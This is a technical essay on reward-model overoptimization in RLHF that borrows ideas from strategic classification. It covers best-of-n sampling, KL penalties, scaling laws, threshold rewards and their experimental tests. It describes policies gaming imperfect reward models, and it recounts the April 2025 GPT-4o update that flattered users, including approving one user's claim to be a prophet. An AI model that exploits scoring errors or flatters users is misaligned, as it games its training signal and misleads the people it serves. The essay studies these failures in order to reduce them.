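# Strategy-robust classifier design and conservative reward models: which prescriptions carry over, and how far they reduce overoptimization

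## Optimizing a language model against a learned score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Pretraining only teaches the model to predict the next word of a text, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict the outcome of those comparisons, and then adjust the language model until its answers score highly on the reward model. The reward model only approximates the quality the designer wants, called the true reward, and strong enough optimization finds the responses that the reward model overrates. Designers of admission tests and spam filters face a similar problem, because applicants and spammers can adapt to pass. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules for that situation, and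 some of its advice may apply to reward models.

The policy is the language model being optimized, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the same model before optimization, usually after supervised training on good example answers.

### From comparisons to a score

The score is learned from human judgements about which of two answers is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer, and the dataset records the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Such comparisons are easier to collect than ideal answers, since a person can often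 pick the better of two replies without being able to write the ideal one.

To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in its usual form. Each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

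where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

over the dataset. The loss is large where the loser outscores the winner and close to zero where the winner already leads by a wide margin. The reward model itself is normally a language model with its last layer removed and a new layer in its place that outputs a single number.

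The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the zero of the scale is a convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) was an early full run of the method, on summaries of Reddit posts. It shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, did the same with its labelers' demonstrations. A threshold on a reward therefore has to be defined relative to a chosen reference point.

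The labels used to train the reward model are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers with some care, but the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The training loss also constrains the reward model's scores only on responses similar to those in the dataset. Its scores for very different responses are extrapolations, and optimization tends to lead towards such responses.

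### Best-of-n

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. The developer draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. This defines a new policy that favours high-scoring responses more strongly as n grows. The standard measure of how far the new policy is from the reference policy is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, then average over responses drawn from the new policy. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical.

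For best-of-n the literature long gave the divergence as exactly

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to about 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not an equality. Their counterexample has two possible responses, equally likely, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the policy approaches certainty of the good response and its divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every single response is so improbable that n draws hardly ever contain a repeat; more precisely, when n² times the probability of the likeliest response is far below one. Long free-text answers will usually meet that condition at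 moderate n. One-word answers will not, and for them a graph that uses the formula overstates how far the policy has moved.

Best-of-n is inherently restrained because it can return only a response that appears among its n draws from the reference policy. No response can therefore become more than n times as likely as it was under that policy. If the reward model absurdly overrates a string that the reference policy produces once in a billion draws, best-of-16 will almost never return it.

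### Reinforcement learning with a charge for moving

Reinforcement learning has no such cap. Here the developer changes the model's parameters, step by step, so that high-scoring responses become more probable, and repeated steps can take the policy a long way. The usual objective therefore contains a KL penalty:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

with a weight β that the developer sets. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses near those that the reward model saw in training. The InstructGPT paper applied the penalty at every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word), with the stated aim of mitigating overoptimization.

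This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive along with its history. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

so it is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β). Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses and only makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum for real text, which is why developers approach the optimum by training. (Rafailov and colleagues found a rearrangement in which Z(x) cancels, and so could train a policy on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. This is direct preference optimization, or DPO.)

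The penalty acts as a cost of moving: the policy shifts probability to a response that was rare under the reference policy only if its score is high enough to offset the penalty. The formula also shows how strongly a scoring error affects the policy. Suppose two responses have equal true quality and equal probability under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one of them by a single point. At β = 1 the optimal policy produces the overrated response 2.7 times as often as the other; at β = 0.1 it does so about 22,000 times as often. Underrating a response does less harm, because the response becomes rare but the policy can usually find another that is as good, whereas an overrated response crowds out the rest. This asymmetry is the basic argument for a conservative reward, which is a score set below the best estimate where that estimate may be too high.

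### The rise and fall of the true reward

Overoptimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising under optimization while the true reward stalls or falls. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on fresh examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model improves at what the reward model measures even on fresh prompts, but that measure no longer tracks the true reward.

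Observing overoptimization requires knowing the true reward, and asking people to rate tens of thousands of responses at every stage of training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a method that later experimenters have largely adopted. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy alone and scored the results with both models. The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxies because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate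 Overoptimization* (2023) explains, the difference in size is meant to imitate the gap between human preferences and any network of finite capacity.

The two curves start out together. At first the gold score rises with the proxy score, since much of what the proxy has learned is right; then it flattens, and then it falls, while the proxy score goes on climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the gold curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, let the initial policy's score be zero, and let a and b be fitted constants, different for each method of optimization. Then

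gold score under best-of-n = d(a − b·d)

gold score under reinforcement learning = d(a − b·log d).

In both formulas, a determines the early gain and b the later damage. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and loses the whole gain by about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The second formula cannot hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked its predictions at n = 60,000.

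Bigger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, a stayed the same across sizes and b shrank as the proxy grew, so the gold score declined later and more gently, but its early climb was no steeper. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters started higher and gained less than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Their results look much alike when plotted against the proxy score instead.

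Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would slow the rise of the gold score but would not make it fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise. The expected gold score still rises, but only by a fraction of the proxy's rise, equal to the gold score's share of the total variance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy will have learned to reward length, and optimization will lengthen answers past the point where extra length helps.

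Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, though common in practice, worked like early stopping. With a larger β the policy stopped at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than in a run without a penalty. They warned that this could depend on their training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments with no penalty. If the finding holds more widely, penalizing movement away from the initial policy limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't improve the result at a given divergence, and any further improvement has to come from a better score.

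These results come from models of the GPT-3 generation and prompts from a single source, and Gao and colleagues advised caution in extrapolating to systems that can manipulate their evaluator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work in which the pattern persists. DPO and related methods train no separate reward model but show a similar decline, sometimes before a single pass through the data. Later theory finds the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished responses, including best-of-n. Reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring do better on validation data, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, with smaller gains each round. Gao and colleagues had predicted something close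 to this. If a and b stay constant and distances add across rounds, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by b·d·log k, so each additional round adds less.

An imperfect score does not guarantee that the true reward will eventually fall, although Wang and colleagues call the decline a structural guarantee. In the noise calculation above, optimizing an imperfect score never lowers the true reward. Whether the reward falls depends on where the errors lie and how strongly the score is optimized. The problem also occurs in released products. Lambert describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model had begun to approve of nearly anything, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. A reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed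 the other training signals. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in comparison tests had preferred it to the previous version.

### Rules for subjects who respond

Strategic classification starts from the same observation about measures and targets. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the family home is a good predictor until the school announces that it counts books, because parents can then buy books and leave them unread. The paper models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits and the other responds. The designer first publishes a rule, and each subject then makes a best response, the change, if any, that brings the most benefit after its cost. A family with 50 books facing a cut-off of 100 buys another 50 if they cost less than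 admission is worth, and otherwise buys none. The designer, who knows roughly what changes cost, anticipates these responses and picks the rule that will classify best after them, which may mean a higher cut-off or less weight on features that are easy to fake.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats RLHF as a case of the same game. The leader is the designer, who commits to a reward model and a penalty weight. The follower is the process that optimizes the policy, and its best response is the penalized optimum given above. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also solves for the leader's best reward, which has a threshold. But the shared description does not guarantee that the advice carries over. The school knows what a book costs and what it means to own one, whereas the designer of a reward model sets the penalty weight by hand and often cannot name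 the features that the score rests on. The questions are therefore whether a rule designed for subjects who respond has a working equivalent here and, if so, how much of the fall in the true reward it prevents.

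## What strategic classification prescribes and what corresponds to it

In the model of Hardt and colleagues, each subject has features x and a true label h(x), which records whether the subject deserves acceptance. The designer knows h only from labelled examples and publishes a rule f. The subjects then change their features, and the designer succeeds on each subject for whom f of the new features equals h of the original ones. Any change made in response to f is therefore fake by definition, because it alters what the designer sees but not what the subject deserves.

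A cost function c(x, x′), known to both sides, gives the cost of changing features x to x′. A subject whom the rule would reject best responds by changing to the lowest-cost x′ that the rule accepts, provided that cost is below the value of acceptance. Everyone else keeps their original features.

The designer could choose among a vast number of rules, but for one family of costs the choice comes down to a single number. A cost is separable if it has the form

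c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)},

which is the price of the destination less a credit for the starting point, and never below zero. The price of extra books has this form. Now take any rule at all, and let p be the lowest c₂ among the features it accepts. A subject who needs to move will go to a point with that price, so with acceptance worth v the rule ends up accepting exactly the subjects with c₁(x) > p − v. Two rules with the same p accept the same people, however different they look on paper. The designer may as well use the simplest of them, which accepts everything with c₂ of at least p, and can find the best p by counting errors on the labelled examples.

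This works however complicated h is, because the subjects' moves smooth out any finer detail in the rule. It does not work for costs in general. Even when the cost behaves like an ordinary distance, Hardt and colleagues prove that closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, object that distance-like costs are the natural ones in many problems and are not separable.

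### A raised threshold, worked through

Suppose a single number x describes each applicant, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants with x of at least 0.5 are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff and raising x subtracts 4 per unit, so nobody raises x by more than 0.25.

With the threshold at 0.5, everyone at 0.25 or above passes, and the rule wrongly admits a quarter of all applicants. With the threshold at 0.75, an applicant at 0.5 breaks even by moving up to it, and anyone lower would lose by doing so. If applicants who break even do move, the rule admits all the qualified applicants and nobody else.

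Qualified subjects bear the cost of this accuracy. Those between 0.5 and 0.75 should be accepted as they are, but now have to move up to the cut-off. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden of a rule as the average cost to a qualified subject of passing. It is zero at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.25 at a threshold of 0.75, a quarter of what acceptance is worth. They prove that accuracy and social burden conflict in general, as long as reaching a higher chance of being qualified always costs more. Under that condition, the most accurate threshold is never below the one that would be most accurate if nobody responded, the burden never falls as the threshold rises, and any gain in accuracy over the no-response threshold adds to the burden. They recommend that institutions choose a threshold between the two.

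The perfect result also depends on knowing how far people can move. Suppose the designer assumes a reach of 0.25 and sets the threshold at 0.75. If the true reach is 0.35, everyone from 0.40 upwards passes, and the rule wrongly accepts the applicants between 0.40 and 0.50, a tenth of the total. If the true reach is 0.15, only those from 0.60 upwards pass, and the rule wrongly rejects the qualified applicants between 0.50 and 0.60, also a tenth. In both cases the raised threshold makes fewer errors than the ordinary one, which would have wrongly accepted 35% of applicants in the first case and 15% in the second. The raised threshold makes more errors only when the true reach is less than half of what the designer assumed.

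### Planning for costs the designer does not know

The errors stayed near a tenth only because the applicants were spread evenly. If nine in ten had stood between 0.40 and 0.50, the same misjudgment of the reach would have let all of them in. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove a more general result for linear rules over many features. For any two cost functions that assign even slightly different costs to movement, and any ε between 0 and ½, there is a population on which each cost function has its own error-free rule, but using the first one's rule when the second holds misclassifies a share ε of subjects. The opposite mistake misclassifies a share 1 − ε, so at ε = ½ both rules do no better than chance when used under the wrong cost function.

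The proof constructs the population to fit the designer's mistake, so it rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that large losses are typical. A second result assumes a milder population of two bell-shaped groups, one on each side of the boundary. If each group's centre lies two standard deviations from the boundary, the formula gives a loss of about 6 percentage points of accuracy when the designer misjudges how far subjects can raise their scores by one standard deviation, and about 23 points when the error is two. Mistakes about cost do the most harm for the features that are least costly to change, because a subject's reach, the distance they can move, is the value of acceptance divided by the cost per unit. If acceptance is worth 1, mistaking a cost of 0.01 for 0.02 misjudges the reach by 50 units, whereas mistaking 1 for 2 misjudges it by half a unit.

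Assuming that everyone can move a long way does not solve the problem, because it sets the threshold too high for some qualified applicants to reach. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend a minimax design, in which the designer specifies a set of costs that should contain the true one and picks the rule with the smallest worst-case error over that set. In the example, if the reach may be anything from 0.15 to 0.35, the minimax threshold is 0.75, which misclassifies at most a tenth of applicants. Preparing only for the longest reach would give a threshold of 0.85, which would wrongly reject a fifth of all applicants if the reach were actually 0.15. Minimax design is therefore less strict than assuming the longest reach whenever errors in both directions count.

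For linear rules, the computation is manageable. The cost function affects a given rule's training loss only through one number, the largest rise in score that is worth its cost to a subject. The algorithm finds the worst value of that number by sorting the training examples, adjusts the rule to reduce the loss at that value, and repeats. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also add a penalty on the same number, which makes the optimization well behaved and moves weight away from features that are easy to change.

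### Less weight on what is easy to fake

Economists had reached that last piece of advice with a different argument. The threshold of 0.75 separated the applicants perfectly because all of them could raise x by the same amount. When people differ in how well they can game a rule, a high x may reflect quality or skill at gaming, and no threshold can separate the two. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a designer who estimates a quality η as βx plus a constant. Each subject shows x = η + mβγ, where γ is individual gaming ability and m measures how manipulable the data are. The more weight β the designer puts on x, the more people game it.

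With m = 1, and with η and γ uncorrelated and each of variance 1, the mean squared error at the best constant is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too little to real quality, and the second is the error from gaming. A naive designer, who fits the rule to data from before anyone had a reason to game, chooses β = 1 and gets an error of 1, no better than ignoring x. A designer who re-estimates β after each round of responses, until it stops changing, settles at 0.68 with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. It is below 0.68 because 0.68 is already the best fit to the data it produces, so lowering β slightly from there barely worsens the fit but noticeably reduces gaming. The designer has to keep β at 0.59 after people respond to it, because re-estimating from the new data would give 0.74, and using that larger weight would increase gaming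 again.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, extend the idea to many features and make it usable on data. With quadratic costs, a subject who would naturally show features x moves to x + C⁻¹β, where the matrix C holds the costs of changing each feature. Their estimator is least squares with that response written in:

choose β₀ and β to minimize the average of [y − β₀ − β·(x + C⁻¹β)]².

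They tested it on simulated data in which the most informative feature was also the easiest to fake, a case they chose to show how ordinary methods fail. Ordinary least squares had a squared error of 0.27 before people changed their behaviour in response and 3,961 afterwards. Retraining on all the data gathered so far reduced the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, and after a thousand rounds to 1.96. The new estimator reached 1.94 on its first attempt. But its error on unmanipulated data was 9.2, so a designer comparing the two rules on ordinary validation data would have wrongly picked least squares. When the team gave the new estimator costs that were double the true values and ignored the links between features, its error rose to 10.8, still far below that of least squares.

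Björkegren and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, whose phones had an app that recorded their use. The team first paid participants to change single habits, to measure how hard each was to change. Outgoing messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and a simple average was easier to shift than a measure of variability. The team then offered rewards to people whose phone use looked like that of, for example, a high earner. Disclosing the rule reduced the accuracy of standard methods by 23% on average and that of the new estimator by about 8%. This is unusually direct evidence for a strategic prescription, but the result depended on measuring how hard each feature was to manipulate.

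### Training on anticipated responses

A more general method leaves the form of the rule open and changes the data used to train it. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, minimize the average loss of f on the features each subject would show after responding to f. In the threshold example, training on the original features leads to 0.5, and training on the responses leads to 0.75. A tiny change in the rule can make a subject switch abruptly from keeping their features to changing them, and gradient methods cannot handle this discontinuity. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore compute the response in a differentiable layer of the model, so that each training step accounts for how the subjects would react to it.

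Sometimes a subject's best response has a simple formula. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) considers a linear score w·x with a cut-off b, where changing each feature by one unit takes a set amount of effort. A subject puts all their effort into the feature that raises the score most per unit of effort, and stops at the cut-off. The rule therefore accepts everyone whose original w·x is at least b − S(w), where S(w) is the largest rise a subject can manage. The method trains on this shifted score without simulating any moves. The raised threshold is the special case in which S(w) is 0.25.

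Non-linear models have no such formula, so the designer has to search for the response. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) compares responses found by following the gradient with exact ones on a linear rule, where both can be computed. With the gradient method, some simulated subjects moved further past the boundary than necessary, and others who could have gamed the rule did not move. Every subject whose move the search missed can still game a rule trained on such responses.

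### When the response may be an improvement

All of this advice assumes that applicants respond to the rule by changing how qualified they look, not how qualified they are. But an applicant who studies for an exam can improve the ability it measures. If every move in the worked example made the applicant truly better, raising the threshold would be a mistake. With a threshold of 0.5, applicants between 0.25 and 0.5 would improve enough to reach it, so the rule would admit 75% of applicants, all of them qualified. With a threshold of 0.75, those applicants would not try to improve, and the rule would admit only 50%.

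In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) let subjects choose between improvement and manipulation. Improvement takes more effort, tends to raise the score further and makes the subject qualified, while manipulation only raises the score. Both have uncertain effects. A firm that anticipates these choices sets a higher threshold than one that does not, because the higher threshold deters many unqualified subjects from manipulating. When improvement takes little enough effort, the higher threshold also leads more people to improve, both qualified and unqualified. When improvement takes too much effort, nobody improves, and the higher threshold only reduces manipulation by the unqualified and increases it by the qualified. The proof requires several conditions on the distributions of scores and effects, including that manipulation works equally well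 for qualified and unqualified subjects. The result therefore shows that a higher threshold can encourage improvement, but not that it usually will.

### The counterparts

The most literal equivalent of raising the threshold in reward modelling is to subtract a constant from every score. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because only differences between scores matter. An effective equivalent has to lower the scores of some responses relative to others, and the table lists one candidate for each prescription. An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task.

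| Prescription | Counterpart in reward modelling | Assumption it needs | Source of the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Pay a reward only above a cut-off score | Responses above the cut-off are truly better, and the designer knows how far optimization can lift a poor one | *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* |
| Plan for the worst cost in a set | Worst-case optimization: use the lowest score that any member of an ensemble gives | For each overrated response, at least one member does not overrate it | Inference |
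| Put less weight on features that are easy to fake | Make the score depend less on such features, for instance length; or weight averaging, which merges several reward models into one | The designer can name the features, or separately trained models lean on different ones | Inference |
| Train on anticipated responses | An adversarially trained reward model: search for responses it overrates, and retrain on them | The search finds what the policy would find, and the new labels are right | Inference |

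The table uses the game described in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* as its framework. The three inferred pairings are based on structural similarity, and some are closer than others. Adversarial training closely matches its counterpart in strategic classification, since both use the rule's own consequences to train it. Worst-case optimization is a looser match, because a minimax designer weighs wrongful acceptance against wrongful rejection, while taking the lowest score guards only against overrating. Guarding only against overrating is defensible here because an overrated response crowds out the others, but it is the plain pessimism that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn against. Weight averaging is the loosest match, because it doesn't require anyone to measure how hard a feature is to fake, or even to know which features the averaging has made less influential.

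### Where the analogy breaks

In strategic classification, the designer has correct labels but is unsure how subjects will respond. For costs that depend only on distance, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that a designer who can predict every response loses no accuracy to gaming. In reward modelling, the response is better known than the correct scores, because a formula gives the optimal policy. From the formula, the designer can tell only that the policy will favour high scores, not which of those scores are errors. A designer who knew the errors would correct the reward model and would not need to plan for the policy's response. A conservative reward therefore needs independent evidence of where the score is likely to be too high. The classic prescriptions do not provide it, because they take the labels as given.

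The two settings also differ in who responds. A school has many applicants and can reject some of them, whereas a reward model scores a single policy, which must answer every prompt and which the designer optimizes in order to change its answers. Sundaram and colleagues distinguish attackers, who want the classifier to be wrong, from subjects who simply want to be accepted. The policy belongs with the latter, because its training rewards a high score whether the answer is good or bad. Its incentives therefore match the designer's wherever the reward model is right. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, examine the extreme case in which subjects and designer want the same thing, and find that standard training losses suit even that case badly.

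The designer also judges the policy's final response, so a change that makes the answer better counts as an improvement. That puts reward modelling closer to Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model than to the original one, but the costs differ. Their firm can use a threshold to favour improvement because improving and manipulating have different costs and effects. The KL penalty is the same for a correct answer and a wrong one that are equally unusual. A higher β therefore holds back improvement and gaming alike, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked like early stopping.

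## Setting a threshold and a ceiling on the reward

Subtracting a constant c from every score cannot act as a raised threshold. Best-of-n still returns the same response, because the order of the scores is the same. In the KL-penalized optimum, the weight of each response becomes

exp((r − c)/β) = exp(−c/β) · exp(r/β),

so subtracting c multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels against the same factor in Z(x). This holds even if c differs from prompt to prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tried it in training, subtracting a reference score for each prompt, and saw no change in performance.

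Multiplying every score by a positive constant affects the penalized policy only as a change in β would. It has no effect on best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. A new score that never reverses this order can change best-of-n's choice only by making some responses tie, in which case best-of-n picks among them at random.

A cut-off like the school's requires an option to reject. A system would have that option if it could decline a prompt, for instance by giving a standard refusal or passing the question to a person. It would then answer only when the best response outscored the refusal by a margin c. Raising c would make it decline more prompts, including some it would have answered well. Without a reject option, the designer has to change the shape of the score.

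### The best reward between zero and a ceiling

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* models reward design as a Stackelberg game. The designer assigns a utility u to each response and chooses a reward r, which can differ from u but must lie between 0 and a ceiling B. The policy then maximizes expected r minus a KL penalty. The designer wants the policy's responses to have the highest possible average utility.

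Suppose a political question has two possible responses. The reference policy gives a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values them at 1 and 2 respectively, so the average utility is 1.1. With β = 1 and r = u, the probability of the neutral response rises to 23% and the average utility to 1.23. If the designer instead gives the neutral response a reward of 3 and the left-leaning one 0, the probability of the neutral response rises to 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

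The main theorem states that the best reward always has this form. For each prompt there is a threshold m*, and the best reward is 0 for responses with utility below m* and B for responses above it. The proof rests on one derivative. Raising the reward of a single response slightly changes the policy's average utility at the rate

(1/β) · (probability of the response) · (its utility − the policy's average utility).

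It therefore helps to raise the reward to B for every response whose utility is above the policy's average, and to lower it to 0 for every response whose utility is below. The threshold m* must equal the average utility of the optimized policy, which itself depends on the threshold. In the two-response case, m* is 1.69.

Writing k for exp(B/β), the condition rearranges to

m* − (average u) = (k − 1) · (average of max(u − m*, 0)),

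with both averages taken under the reference policy. The right-hand side is never negative, so the threshold never lies below the reference policy's average, and it rises with k. Take three responses with utilities 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, for an average of 0.6. At B/β = 1 the threshold is 0.88, and the designer rewards the two better responses. At B/β = 3 it is 1.52, and only the best one earns a reward. A longer reach calls for a higher cut-off, as it did in the admissions example, but here the reason is that a policy that can move further should no longer settle for a middling response.

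A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, so the designer estimates m* from a sample drawn from the reference policy. For a trial value m, the designer averages w · (u − m) over the sample, where w is 1 for responses below m and k for the rest. This average falls as m rises and reaches zero at m*, so the designer can find m* by bisection, raising m when the average is positive and lowering it when the average is negative. Each trial halves the interval that contains m*. In the two-response case, with exact probabilities instead of a sample, the average is 0.55 at m = 1.5 and −0.17 at m = 1.75, and the search closes in on 1.69.

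A hard step has practical drawbacks. It gives every response above the threshold the same reward, and a tiny change in u near m* can flip the reward from 0 to B. The team therefore smooths the step with a sigmoid,

r = B · σ(α(u − m*)),

where α sets how steep it is. As α approaches zero, all rewards become equal and the policy returns to the reference policy. As α grows, the curve approaches the step.

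The threshold matters less than it appears to in the two-response case. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 would have produced the same policy, and so would keeping r = u and lowering β to one third. The result improved because the policy moved further from the reference policy, with the KL divergence rising from 0.07 to 1.00. At any given divergence, no reward achieves a higher average utility than u itself with a suitable β. The threshold reward is optimal when the range of the reward is limited instead of the divergence. Under that limit, no response can become more than k times as likely as it was under the reference policy, just as best-of-n can make no response more than n times as likely.

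### Tests of the threshold reward

The team tested the method by steering a fixed model as it generated text, and left its use in training to future work. One of the two steering methods, ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search), takes the ten most likely next tokens, scores the text so far with each one added, and picks the token with the highest sum of log-probability and reward divided by β. The other, controlled decoding, trains a small network to predict the final score from a partial response, and uses those predictions in place of the scores for the partial text.

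Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, two open models with 8 billion parameters, each answered 1,000 test prompts per dataset. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP, a set of Reddit posts with ranked replies. The team compared the sigmoid version with the plain score and two rescalings. Min-max maps the sampled scores to the range 0 to B, and mean-std subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The table gives the average response score.

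| Setting | No steering | Plain score | Min-max | Mean-std | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| SHP, Qwen, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| SHP, Qwen, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
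| SHP, Llama, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

The threshold reward scored highest in all six settings, by between 0.06 and 0.27 points over the next best. (The team left out controlled decoding with Llama, where even the plain score brought no improvement.) But the same reward model both steered and scored the responses, and its score would also rise under overoptimization. Scoring with a second reward model is a better test. In three settings that did this, the threshold reward again scored highest, beating the plain score by 0.20, 0.31 and 0.06. The smallest lead came from a pair of reward models that disagreed on 40% of comparisons.

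GPT-4 also compared the responses on 300 prompts per setting. It rated the threshold reward's response as good or better in 67% of comparisons with the plain score, 70% with min-max and 67% with mean-std. Because ties count as successes, these rates are weaker evidence than they appear. Two equally good methods would each reach 67% if a third of the comparisons were ties.

These comparisons also provide little evidence about overoptimization because of how the team set β. In each setting, they chose the reward strength 1/β at which the plain score did best before reward hacking set in, then used it for every method. The main results therefore show a gain in a range where optimizing the plain score had not yet led to reward hacking.

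The experiments also do not test the threshold that the theorem prescribes. In the ARGS runs, the ceilings and penalty weights would allow k to reach between 55 and 1,800, but the team capped it at 2 for numerical stability. In the three-response example, k = 2 gives a threshold of only 0.80, compared with 1.52 for k = 20. The position of the threshold does seem to matter somewhat. In an ablation on SHP with Qwen, setting it at the plain average of the sampled scores gave 3.30 under ARGS and 3.18 under controlled decoding, compared with 3.40 and 3.37 for the computed threshold.

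### When the learned score is wrong

The theorem treats u as the user's true utility. In practice u is a learned score that may be wrong, so the threshold that is optimal for u may not be optimal for the user. Two changes to the political example illustrate this.

Suppose first that the example also includes a string of nonsense, which the reference policy produces once in a thousand draws and the reward model gives 10 points. With the plain score and β = 1, the optimal policy produces the nonsense 87% of the time. With the threshold reward and B = 3, it does so less than 1% of the time. The ceiling provides all of this protection, because the nonsense easily clears the threshold but earns only the maximum reward of 3.

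Suppose instead that there is no nonsense response, but the reward model overrates the left-leaning response at 2.1 instead of 1. The plain score leaves the neutral response at 9%, about where it began. The threshold reward turns the left-leaning response's lead of 0.1 into a lead of 3 and cuts the neutral response to 0.6%. A hard threshold therefore magnifies small errors near the cut-off. The sigmoid version avoids most of this harm, and at α = 2 it leaves the neutral response at about 9%. The team also lowered the ceiling for any prompt whose sampled responses all scored about the same, which helps in this case.

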